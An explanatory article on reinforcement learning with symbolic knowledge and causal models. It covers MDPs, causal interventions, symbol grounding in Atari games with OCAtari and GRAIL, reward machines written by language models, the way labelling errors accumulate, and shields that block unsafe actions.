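# Symbolic Knowledge and Causal Models in Reinforcement Learning: Constraining, Explaining and Testing Learned Behaviour

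## Reinforcement learning, symbols and causes: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward. Over thousands or millions of steps, the agent shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023) recounts successes of RL, including programs that beat the best human players at Go and StarCraft II. Chatbot developers use a version of RL to fit their chatbots' answers to human preferences.

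Training usually produces a neural network, which is a long list of numbers and a recipe for turning an observation into an action. The network often works well, but an engineer can't read the reasons for its actions in the numbers. For example, no single line in it keeps a robot out of a fire. The network may also have learned to rely on a cue that merely accompanied success during training, and nobody will notice until the cue no longer predicts success.

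Researchers have tried two remedies, sometimes together. Symbolic methods add explicit statements with a defined meaning, such as rules or short programs, to steer the agent or describe what it has learned. Causal methods add a model of what causes what, to distinguish real causes from things that merely accompany them.

### States, policies and values

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For example, a robot on a grid of cells might have to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without driving into a cell of lava. The state is the robot's cell and whether it holds coffee. The state has to include the coffee because "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes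 next depend only on the present state and action, and the reward for entering the office depends on whether the robot has the coffee.

Many agents cannot observe the full state. A camera image of a door may match twenty places in a building, so an agent that receives only the image needs some memory of where it has been to tell them apart. Researchers call this a partially observable MDP.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its success over one run, or episode, is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted:

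G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a quicker route is worth slightly more. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.99 suits a horizon of about a hundred steps. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

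Two functions summarise how good a policy is. V(s) is the average return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Q is more convenient for choosing actions, because an agent with an accurate Q for the best policy only has to take the action with the highest value. To choose actions using V, the agent also needs to know where each action leads.

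A policy-gradient agent runs its policy, estimates how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would alter the expected return, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises it. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of Q and after each step moves it part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

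Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose that α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all estimates start at zero. The robot carries coffee into the office and earns 1, so its estimate for that move rises to 0.5. In the next episode, it earns nothing for the step before that move, but updates that step's estimate to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Value spreads backwards from the reward one step at a time, which is one reason these methods need so much experience. In deep RL, a neural network represents the Q values or the policy in place of a table, and the same corrections adjust the network's parameters. Model-based agents save experience by first learning a model of the transitions and rewards and then planning with it.

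This scheme represents everything as a number, so the reward does not distinguish between actions that are forbidden and actions that are only undesirable. A designer can attach a penalty of 1 to the lava, which lowers the Q value of driving into it. But if the coffee is worth 10 and the way around is long, the optimal policy for the MDP may still be to drive through the lava.

### What a symbol adds to a vector

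A neural network processes vectors. For example, its layers might turn a camera image into 512 numbers. Vectors cope well with noise and with degrees of similarity. According to a table in *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), symbolic systems generalise well and people can read them, but they handle images and other raw data badly, while neural systems have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. This comparison is too simple to describe any particular system, but it fairly explains why people want to combine the two.

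A symbol has a meaning that does not depend on the network. A person can check whether near(agent, lava) is true by looking. Any one of the 512 numbers may have no such meaning, and its role can change when the network is retrained. Symbols can also be combined. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, imagine an agent that has learned to deliver coffee and mail to an office and now has to deliver coffee or mail. In words, the tasks differ by only one connective, and an agent that represents "deliver coffee" and "deliver mail" separately can reuse both. For a standard RL agent, the tasks are two reward functions, and it is unclear what it should carry over from the first to the second.

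Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about perception. Someone who has played Pong but is new to Breakout sees at once that it also has a paddle and a ball, whereas a deep network must build up statistics about the new screen before anything like that similarity can emerge. The authors add that neural networks might themselves come to carry out the symbolic operations, so their argument is more about how an agent organises its information than about what processes it.

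Symbols come in several forms, which differ in how much they can express.

- A proposition is a statement that is true or false at a given moment: "the robot holds coffee".
- A predicate is a property or relation with slots for objects: near(agent, lava), and with another object in the slot, near(agent, office).
- A logical rule draws a conclusion from conditions: "if lava lies directly ahead, then do not move forward".
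- An automaton is a finite set of states with events that switch between them: "no coffee" becomes "holding coffee" at the machine, and "holding coffee" becomes "delivered" at the office.
- A program is a sequence of instructions with conditions and loops: "until at the office, turn left if lava lies ahead, otherwise move forward".

The rule above covers only the present moment. The automaton adds memory, because its current state records what has already happened, and the program adds a procedure.

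Using symbols raises what philosophers and AI researchers call the symbol grounding problem, because someone or something has to decide when a symbol such as near(agent, lava) is true. In classical AI, programmers did this by hand, and Garnelo and colleagues blame this for much of that tradition's disappointing results. In an RL agent, a labelling function computes which symbols are true from a raw observation. If it fails to detect lava, the rules about lava are not triggered.

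Authors apply the word "neurosymbolic" loosely, to almost anything that has both a network and some text in it. Mättas, Järv and Tammet use a stricter definition in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work up to mid-2026. A system qualifies only if it contains symbols with well-defined operations on them, and those operations take a direct part in learning or inference. A language model's written-out reasoning qualifies only once it has a form that another component can check or execute.

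### Causes: pressure, barometer and storm

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out.

- Air pressure is low on 30% of days and high on the rest.
- The barometer shows the true pressure, except that on 5% of days a fault makes it show the opposite.
- A storm depends on the pressure alone: draw a number u at random between 0 and 1, and there is a storm if u is below 0.8 on a low-pressure day or below 0.1 on a high-pressure day.

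Someone who only looks at the barometer can forecast storms well. When the needle points to low, the pressure really is low 89% of the time, and the chance of a storm is 72%. When it points to high, the chance of a storm is 12%.

Now somebody opens the case and pushes the needle to low. This is an intervention, written do(barometer = low), which sets a variable from outside, whatever its usual causes. To compute its effect, one replaces the barometer's own equation with the fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. The barometer does not appear in the storm equation, so the chance of a storm is the same as on any day, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%.

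| Condition | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|
| Needle observed at low | 72% |
| Needle observed at high | 12% |
| Needle pushed to low | 31% |
| Needle pushed to high | 31% |
| Pressure itself set to low | 80% |
| Pressure itself set to high | 10% |

Consider an agent that is rewarded for keeping a house dry. If its task is to close the shutters before a storm, the barometer is an excellent guide, even though the needle doesn't cause the weather. Now suppose the agent also has an arm that can move the needle, and is trained only on records of days when nobody touched the barometer. In those records a high needle goes with dry weather, so the agent could conclude that holding the needle high prevents storms, and nothing in the data would contradict this. An agent that learned by acting would soon find that pushing the needle has no effect on the weather. This is an advantage of trial and error,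 but it protects only against mistakes about actions the agent has tried. It gives no warning that the shutter policy will fail if the barometer breaks.

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in the same case if one variable had been different. Suppose the pressure was low yesterday and there was a storm, and we want to know whether there would have been a storm under high pressure. We calculate this in three steps: we use the facts to narrow down the noise, change the variable, and run the equations again with the narrowed noise. Since there was a storm at low pressure, the noise u must have been below 0.8. Under high pressure a storm needs u below 0.1, so the probability of a storm is 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5%. If somebody had only held the needle at high, there would certainly still have been a storm.

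The 12.5% figure requires more assumptions than the forecasts do. Suppose the weather depended on one random draw on low-pressure days and a separate one on high-pressure days. Every entry in the table and the result of every experiment would stay the same, but yesterday's storm would provide no information about the second draw, so the counterfactual probability would be 10%. Claims such as "the agent would have braked if the light had been red" therefore require the equations themselves, or a simulator that can replay the episode with the same random numbers.

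An MDP is already a coarse causal model. One can write its next state as a function of the current state, the action and some noise, and *Reinforcement Learning* notes in a footnote that causality researchers call this a structural equation model. But this single equation covers the whole state, so it predicts what follows from an action without separating the pressure from the needle that shows it. A structural causal model adds this separation.

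### Where explicit knowledge can enter an agent

Knowledge can be added to the coffee robot in six places, including its observations, permitted actions and reward. The robot can observe a list of true statements (the lava is two cells north, the robot holds coffee) instead of raw pixels. A shield, a component that removes or replaces actions that would break a safety rule, can block the move into the lava before the robot makes it. The reward can come from a reward machine, an automaton that tracks the progress of the errand and determines which reward applies.

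The policy itself can be a set of rules or a program, so that a person can read exactly what the robot runs. Alternatively, an analyst can leave the network as it is and afterwards fit a description to it, such as a decision tree that imitates its choices. Finally, a designer can state in the model of the environment which variables cause which, or an algorithm can try to learn this.

The effect of wrong knowledge depends on where it is used. If a rule in a shield is wrong, it stays in force until somebody fixes it, because the agent never gets to try the action that would expose the mistake. Errors in the starting values of a Q function can fade as the agent gains experience. A wrong description added after learning misleads its readers but does not change the agent's behaviour.

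Surveys classify neurosymbolic RL differently. Acharya and colleagues sort it by whether the neural or the symbolic component assists the other: a network can extract symbols for a symbolic solver, a symbolic component can supply knowledge to a network that makes the decision, or the two can alternate. Mättas and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of interface and class shields as enforcement at the time of action. By their test, a decision tree makes an agent neurosymbolic if it chooses the actions, but not if it only describes a finished network.

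### Early systems

The idea of giving a neural network knowledge before or during training is older than deep learning. In 1994, Towell and Shavlik's KBANN (for "knowledge-based artificial neural network") turned if-then rules into a network's starting structure, which training on examples then corrected. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, applied this idea to RL. A person watched a Q-learning agent and occasionally offered advice in a simple programming language. Lecture notes from Kansas State University (2000) describe the steps using an agent learning a video game. A compiler translated the advice into precise conditions, and an extended version of KBANN added the resulting rules to the network that estimated how good each action was. Further learning could then refine the advice.

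Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice led to statistically significant gains in expected reward, at whatever stage of training it was given, and that later advice could add to those gains. The design relies on subsequent learning to correct any bad advice.

Relational reinforcement learning, which reached its full form in 2001, described the states and actions in the Q function with predicates and variables. One entry could then cover any block X on any block Y, whereas an ordinary table has separate entries for block A on block B and for block C on block D. The agent learned these descriptions with inductive logic programming, a family of methods that find logical rules from examples. In the blocks world, a standard toy problem about stacking, it could abstract from the particular goal and reuse what it had learned in easier situations when it met harder ones. But the agent was given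 its predicates in advance, and camera input does not come with predicates.

Garnelo and colleagues addressed that gap in 2016. Their agent moves a plus sign around a screen, gaining a point for each cross it meets and losing one for each circle. A small network, trained beforehand on 5,000 random unlabelled images, picks out the objects and sorts them into types by shape. A tracking step then matches the objects between frames. The agent keeps a separate Q table for each pair of object types, with the change in their relative position as the state. It adds up the values from the tables for nearby objects and takes the action with the highest total. One can trace each choice back to those tables, for instance to a high value for moving up towards a cross.

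The test compared the symbolic agent with DQN, the deep Q-learning system known for playing Atari games, on the share of crosses among the objects each agent collected. When the objects always stood in the same grid, DQN reached 100% within a few hundred epochs (blocks of 100 steps) by learning a safe diagonal path, while the symbolic agent levelled off at about 70%. When the layout changed at random with every game, the symbolic agent again reached about 70%, but DQN was still near 50%, no better than chance, after 1,000 epochs.

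This result is only suggestive, partly because a thousand epochs are 100,000 steps, a short training run for a deep network. The researchers had also built in assumptions that suit this game almost perfectly, namely that objects persist, things that look alike behave alike, and only what is nearby matters. They called the prototype a first step. In *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018) changed how the agent assigns rewards and combines its Q values. They reported that the new version learned consistently faster than both plain Q-learning and the 2016 method. Neurosymbolic work has since spread far beyond toy games. Mättas and colleagues coded 152 papers for their evidence tables, though the papers come from all of AI and only some concern agents that act.

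### Yardsticks

The methods have different aims, so no single number can rank them. For safety, the first measure is the number of violations, meaning steps on which the agent breaks a stated rule, counted separately for training and use. An agent that learns about lava from penalties has to enter the lava before it can learn to avoid it, which is harmless in a simulator but could destroy a real machine. After training, even an agent with no violations in 1,000 independent test episodes could have a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. A mathematical proof can give a stronger guarantee, but only for the property it covers and under its assumptions, so Mättas and colleagues label measured results and formal guarantees separately.

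Return measures whether the agent does its job. It has to be reported alongside violations, because a robot that never moves commits none. The same return can also result from very different behaviour. Garnelo and colleagues point out that an agent that collects ten crosses and nine circles gets the same score as one that collects a single cross, although the first picks up objects almost indiscriminately and the second has made no mistake. They therefore reported the shares of crosses and circles collected.

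Fidelity is the central measure for descriptions of a trained network. It measures how closely the explanation or simpler model matches the behaviour of the original policy, usually as the share of sampled states in which both choose the same action. The score therefore depends on which states are sampled. Even a decision tree that agrees with the network in 98 out of 100 states can be a poor description if the other two are next to a hazard such as lava.

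Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand which action a policy will take. To test it directly, researchers give people the rules and a state, ask them for the action, and record their accuracy and time. Many researchers instead report the number of rules or the depth of the tree, which are easier to measure but only loosely related to simulatability. A tree with several thousand leaves is entirely symbolic, but nobody can follow it. A rule such as "always move right" is easy to simulate even if it misdescribes what the network does.

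Performance after a change in the environment is the hardest of these to fake, because a policy that relies on an accident of its training conditions tends to fail when that accident is removed. The change must be one that was not part of the training. Garnelo and colleagues trained both of their agents only on the fixed grid and tested them on random layouts. The symbolic agent still collected about 70% crosses, slightly worse than when it had trained on random layouts. DQN, which had been perfect on the grid, fell to chance because the diagonal path it had learned there was no help on random layouts.

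## How raw observations become symbols

Rules, automata and programs all work on statements that are true or false, but a camera or a game screen supplies only pixels. The labelling function has to turn one into the other. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, take an example from Kangaroo, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders to reach a child on the top platform. Their example rule is "go right if the agent is left of a ladder". Before an agent can use this rule, it needs four steps:

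1. A detector finds the objects in the frame, here a player and a ladder.
2. It reads off their properties, for instance that the player is at x = 40, the ladder is at x = 120 and both are at the same height.
3. A function for the predicate left_of compares the two positions. It returns true, or a number close to 1 if truth comes in degrees.
4. The agent passes the result to the rule, which makes a move to the right more likely.

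The third step is hard because no single definition of "left of" suits every game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only if the player stands on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the definition has to compare the player's position with the midpoint between two flags.

Propositions also differ in how long they stay true. "The drawer is open" holds until something closes the drawer, and one image is enough to check it. "The agent has just picked up a red ball" is true for a single step, so the labelling function has to compare two successive images.

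### Where the symbols come from

There are five common sources of symbols, and many systems combine several of them.

| Source | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's memory | Decoding work for each game | The agent will only ever run in a simulator, or something else will replace the memory later |
| Definitions by an expert | The expert's time for each environment | The expert's definition suits the task |
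| A trained detector | Training images, often with labels | New images resemble the training images |
| Reward | Many episodes of play | A predicate that earns reward also has its intended meaning |
| A language model | Computing time and checking | General knowledge fits this environment |

The simulator's memory gives the most accurate symbols. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2023) lists the objects in an Atari game with their category, position, size and colour. One version filters the image by colour, which works because Atari programmers drew most objects in a few fixed colours. The other reads the emulated console's 128 bytes of memory and is about 50 times faster.

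These bytes rarely hold plain coordinates. In Kangaroo, for example, the player's height is stored as a category code. To decode a game, the researchers had people, random agents or trained DQN agents play it while the colour filter tracked the objects. They then looked for correlations between each byte and the objects' properties. They could also change a byte and watch what moved on the screen. The 2024 revision covered 44 games by reading memory and 46 by colour filtering.

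OCAtari scored detection by F1, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects reported. Over seven games, the memory version averaged 94%. Two learned object detectors of the time, SPACE and SPOC, averaged 31% and 77%, and scored only 4% and 40% on Tennis. The detectors' scores are now out of date as a measure of what detectors can do. The 94% was measured against OCAtari's own colour filter, so it shows how well the two versions agree. Some of the disagreement comes from blinking or overlapping objects, which are still in memory when the screen does not show them.

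OCAtari also counts only small things the agent can interact with as objects, so its list for Ms. Pac-Man contains the ghosts but not the maze. Even so, agents trained on object positions did at least as well as agents trained on pixels in the eight games that Delfosse and colleagues tried. Results with OCAtari show how good a symbolic policy can be when its perception is nearly perfect, but a robot in a kitchen has no game memory from which to read object positions.

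### How GRAIL learns what a predicate means

With the objects in hand, somebody still has to define the predicates. In BlendRL, an earlier agent that mixes logical rules with a neural policy, experts wrote a function for each predicate in each game. GRAIL builds on BlendRL but learns these functions, using reward and a language model together:

1. OCAtari supplies the objects. A language model writes the rules and, for each predicate, a short Python function with a rough general meaning, called a proxy.
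2. Each predicate gets a small neural network. Its input is the offset between two objects, divided by the screen's width and height, and its output is a truth value between 0 and 1. On a screen 160 pixels wide, the player and ladder above have an offset of (−0.5, 0). Because the network receives only the offset, a meaning learned in one part of the screen carries over to the rest.
3. The agent plays the game. The truth values feed the rules, and the rules give the action probabilities. Every stage is differentiable, so the same policy-gradient update that improves the actions can adjust the predicate networks.
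4. Training also compares each network with its proxy on a 49 × 49 grid of offsets and penalises disagreement.
5. The weight of this penalty can shrink as training goes on, so that experience in the game has the last word.

The penalty at each grid point is the binary cross-entropy between the proxy's value q and the network's value v:

−[q log v + (1 − q) log(1 − v)]

If the proxy gives 0.9 for "left of", the penalty is 0.33 when the network also gives 0.9 and 2.08 when it gives 0.1. Without this penalty, training could swap the meanings of "left" and "right", because the reward does not depend on what each network is named.

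Shindo and colleagues trained in two stages, because an agent cannot tell which rules are useful before it knows what their predicates mean, and the predicates receive a learning signal only through the rules. The first stage used simplified games without enemies, a purely logical policy and fixed rule weights, for 10 million steps. The second froze the predicates and trained a neural policy alongside the rules in the full games for 60 million steps. The proxies came from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. The average returns in the first stage were:

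| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | 1,045 | 453 |
| Predicates learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GPT-4o's predicates, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's predicates, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| Expert predicates | 3,683 | 983 |

The strongest evidence for GRAIL comes from Kangaroo, where neither reward nor a language model was enough alone, but the combination almost matched the expert. In Seaquest, reward alone came close to the expert, so the proxies added little. In Skiing, where scores are negative, refining Claude's predicates with GRAIL improved the score from −5,388 to −5,021, but refining GPT-4o's predicates worsened it slightly, from −5,171 to −5,253. Each average comes from three training runs, and the researchers reported the best of several penalty strengths, which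 somewhat favours GRAIL.

The learned meanings make sense when drawn as maps. In Kangaroo, Claude's proxy for "left of a ladder" covered nearly the whole height of the screen, and GRAIL narrowed it to bands along the platforms. The agent reached more goals in this game as its predicates moved away from the proxies. In Skiing, the region for "left of a flag" moved uphill of the flag, where the skier still has time to steer.

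Results on the full games were more mixed. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with expert predicates. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per episode.

Some learned predicates were also wrong. In some runs, left_of_ladder was true for a ladder on a different platform, and on_ladder was biased towards the top platform regardless of which ladder it was supposed to describe. Shindo and colleagues suspect that the large reward at the top caused this, and found that such errors typically arise when the penalty is too weak. Anyone who read on_ladder in one of these agents' rules would misunderstand what the agent computes, which is a serious problem for a method promoted for its readability.

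### What language models get right

GRAIL's unchanged proxies are one test of how well a language model writes symbols, and in Kangaroo they failed. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) tested a different kind of symbol writing. It gave Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, plain-language descriptions of 12 tasks in a grid world, a simulated robot scene and a 3D room. The model wrote the propositions and then a reward machine for each task, with ten runs per task.

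In every run, the generated propositions could express everything the tasks needed, although the researchers used the same model to translate them into the expert's terms. To check each reward machine, they compared its shortest event sequences for completing the task, up to 15 steps long, with those of an expert's machine. The sequences matched in 114 of 120 runs (95%). The other six machines were malformed, for example because one event led to two different next states. A program can detect such errors before training starts.

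Given the expert's propositions, the model wrote an equivalent machine in all 120 runs when it was asked for one small machine per subtask and these were combined automatically. When asked for the whole machine at once, it succeeded in only 87 of 120 runs, and in none of the 30 runs on three robot tasks that allow several orderings.

A language model can be reliable about the order of subgoals and still be poor at defining "left of", because the task description contains the order, whereas a useful definition of "left of" depends on the layout of a particular game. This evidence comes from only two studies, and the 12 tasks were short and came with careful descriptions of each environment.

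Parac and Ardon also used Gemma 4 as the labelling function, asking it about one proposition at a time. In the grid world and the robot scene, each question came with one reference image in which the proposition held and one in which it didn't. Accuracy varied widely:

| Proposition | True in | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is on a circle (grid world) | 4.3% of frames | 99.4% | 88.5% | 98.7% |
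| Cube is in the drawer (robot) | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drawer is open (robot) | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Window is fully open (robot) | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

Precision is the share of "true" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model found. Accuracy alone means very little for rare events. In the last row, the window is not fully open in 63.9% of frames, so a labeller that always answered "no" would be more accurate than the model.

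Calling such a large model at every step is too slow for live training, so a small network was trained on its answers. In the grid world, the small network corrected almost all of the large model's errors, and its accuracy rounded to 100.0%. For the window, it reached 58.3%, no better than the large model. Training on many examples can average out scattered mistakes, but the small network learns consistent ones.

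### How detection errors add up

If a detector is right 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that it labels a whole 20-step history correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is 82%. But an agent usually tracks several propositions. With five, each labelled with 99% accuracy, a 20-step history contains 100 labels, and the chance that all are right is 37%.

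Labelling errors do the most harm to methods with memory, such as reward machines and temporal-logic rules. A rule that uses only the current frame may choose a bad action when a label is wrong, but it gets a new label at the next step. If the coffee robot's detector falsely reports coffee, the automaton moves to "holding coffee" and stays there, and the robot goes to the office without coffee. Some errors have no effect, such as a false report of the office before the robot has coffee. The 36% is therefore a lower limit on the chance that the automaton ends up in the right state.

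False events also corrupt the training data of methods that learn the automaton from recorded histories. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most of these methods assume a perfect labelling function. A shield may need no memory, but a single missed hazard can make it fail. With a 5% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss in 20 independent encounters with lava is 64%.

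A detection is less reliable when the event is rare. Parac and colleagues consider a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, 10,800 readings will on average include 200 at a coffee machine, which produce 198 correct detections, and 10,600 elsewhere, which produce 106 false ones. The robot is therefore at a machine in only 198 of the 304 detections, or 65%.

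To fix this, they track a probability for each state of the reward machine, called a belief, instead of a single state. After that detection, the robot would assign about 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "no coffee yet", and its policy would receive both numbers.

A belief can still be wrong if it is updated as though repeated errors were independent. Under independence, a second detection in the same cell would raise the 65% to 99.5%. If the sensor makes the same mistake every time it views that cell, the figure should stay at 65%. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested this with an agent that digs for gold, where digging a second time in the same square should not make the agent more confident. Updating that assumed independence performed poorly overall, and updating that accounted for the dependence was much more robust. The 36% also assumes independent errors. If one error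 always repeats through the whole episode, the chance of a perfect history is 95%, but the other 5% of histories are wrong from start to finish.

Parac and Ardon compared ways of tracking the state when Gemma 4 supplied the labels. They used the expert's propositions and reward machines, so the results do not cover a system in which a language model writes those too. On the robot task of opening both the drawer and the window, the agent succeeded 59% of the time when it took every label at face value and 49% when it used a probabilistic belief based on independent updates. Adding physical constraints to that belief, such as that a locked drawer cannot open, raised success to 98%.

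Even the better belief reached only 53% on the task of closing the drawer and window and locking both, against 97% with perfect labels. The method also still needs ground truth, because it uses each proposition's error rates, which the researchers measured on trajectories with correct labels.

### What a formal guarantee covers

A proof about a policy or a shield usually takes the labels as given. Let L(s) be the set of propositions that the labelling function reports in state s, and suppose an engineer proves that L(s) never contains "lava" in any state the coffee robot visits. To conclude that the robot never enters lava, the engineer also needs the premise that L(s) contains "lava" whenever the robot is in lava. If the detector misses some lava, the robot can drive into it without contradicting the proof.

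The second premise is hard to prove because nobody has an exact definition of lava in terms of pixels. An engineer can test the detector on labelled images and estimate how often it misses lava, but that estimate is statistical and applies only to similar images. Mättas and colleagues also warn about the word "grounding", which developers of language-model systems often use to mean retrieving documents or citing sources. Grounding in that sense does not guarantee that a statement is correct.

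Learned predicates have the same problem. An engineer could prove that a GRAIL agent climbs only when on_ladder is true, but the proof would be about the output of the small network called on_ladder. In the runs where that output was skewed towards the top platform, the proof would not show that the agent climbs only on ladders.

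## Rules that block unsafe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard method for building a shield, the component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Its example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to keep energy use low. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

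### A game against the environment

The shield is ready before the agent starts to learn. Building it takes five steps:

1. An engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". "The tank never overflows" becomes G(level < 100), and "a valve that closes stays closed for two more seconds" becomes G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).
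2. A program translates the rule into an automaton that enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule.
3. The engineer supplies an abstract model of the environment, which lists everything that could happen after each action. It needs no probabilities and leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the rule, such as the cost of heating.
4. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game. At each turn the environment picks any observation the model allows, and then the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the automaton ever enters its error state.
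5. The program finds the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in this region.

The program finds the winning region by working backwards from the error state. If the valve has to stay open for one more second at 98 litres, 2 litres could flow in while nothing flows out, so the agent may already have lost. With two seconds to go, 96 litres is too much. Opening a closed valve commits the agent to three seconds, so opening it at 94 litres is unsafe. The program repeats this until it finds no more losing states. The finished shield stops the valve from opening above 93 litres or closing below 4. Simply checking that the level is under 100 would detect the danger too late to prevent the error.

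The guarantee is that no run breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses and however badly it has learned. The shield also always leaves at least one action available. And it interferes as little as possible: it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation no matter what the agent did next. All this depends on several assumptions:

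- The rule is a safety rule, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Never enter lava" qualifies, but "eventually deliver the coffee" does not.
- The environment is an MDP, and the abstract model includes everything it can really do.
- The labelling function is correct.
- The agent starts in the winning region.

If the second assumption fails, the shield may stop working altogether. Alshiekh and colleagues count any event outside the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. In their tank game, such an event leads to a state from which the agent can't lose, so the shield blocks nothing from then on. An engineer can at least detect this failure, since the event proves that the model was wrong.

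### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, so the learning algorithm must handle a list that changes from step to step. A shield placed after the agent passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. This works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

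When the shield replaces the agent's action, it is unclear what the agent should learn about the action it chose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalising the rejected action or giving it the reward from the replacement. Under the second scheme, the agent may learn to rate an unsafe action highly, because the shield always replaces it with a safe one. Under both schemes, the shield has to stay on after training.

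An agent can still learn with a shield. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges to the best policy on MDPs also converges to the best policy that the shield allows. This holds if the shield picks replacement actions from a fixed distribution and, generally, if the agent observes the shield's state as well as the environment's.

The original 2017 experiments covered four kinds of problem. In two grid worlds, only unshielded agents ever received penalties for breaking rules. In one of these, which had a moving opponent, only an agent that submitted rankings of three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. A simulated car driven by a deep Q-learning agent never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented the submarine from running out of oxygen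 and from surfacing early without a diver, and did not lower the score. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.

The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute, but these were small problems. The researchers also had exact models of the grid worlds and read the Seaquest shield's inputs from the simulator. The experiments show that shielding works when the model and labels are correct, but they don't show how hard it is to get a correct model and labels.

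### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield blocks an action if there is any chance, however small, that it will lead to an unavoidable violation. On a slippery floor this may rule out almost everything. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that instead calculates the risk of each action and compares it with a threshold:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

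Here the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from s′ that any policy can achieve. (Probabilistic logic shields, despite their name, make unsafe actions less likely instead of blocking them.)

Suppose the coffee robot has three options. If it drives along the edge of the lava, it slips in one time in ten. If it takes a corridor, it slips one time in ten onto a ramp, from which even the best policy ends in lava one time in ten. It can also wait. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield treats these as follows:

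| Action | Calculation | Risk | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive along the edge | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 | 0.10 | Blocks |
| Take the corridor | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 | 0.01 | Allows |
| Wait | 1 × 0 | 0 | Allows |

With a threshold of 0.005, the robot could only wait, so nobody would get coffee. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky actions, so the risk taken can be higher than the threshold.

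Pranger and Könighofer tested such shields in MiniGridSafe, their extension of a popular library of grid worlds. It automatically writes the formal model of each environment. In the slippery-cliff task, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into lava. On slippery tiles, it has a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt. The researchers trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, running each setup five times. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had only a few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into lava throughout training.

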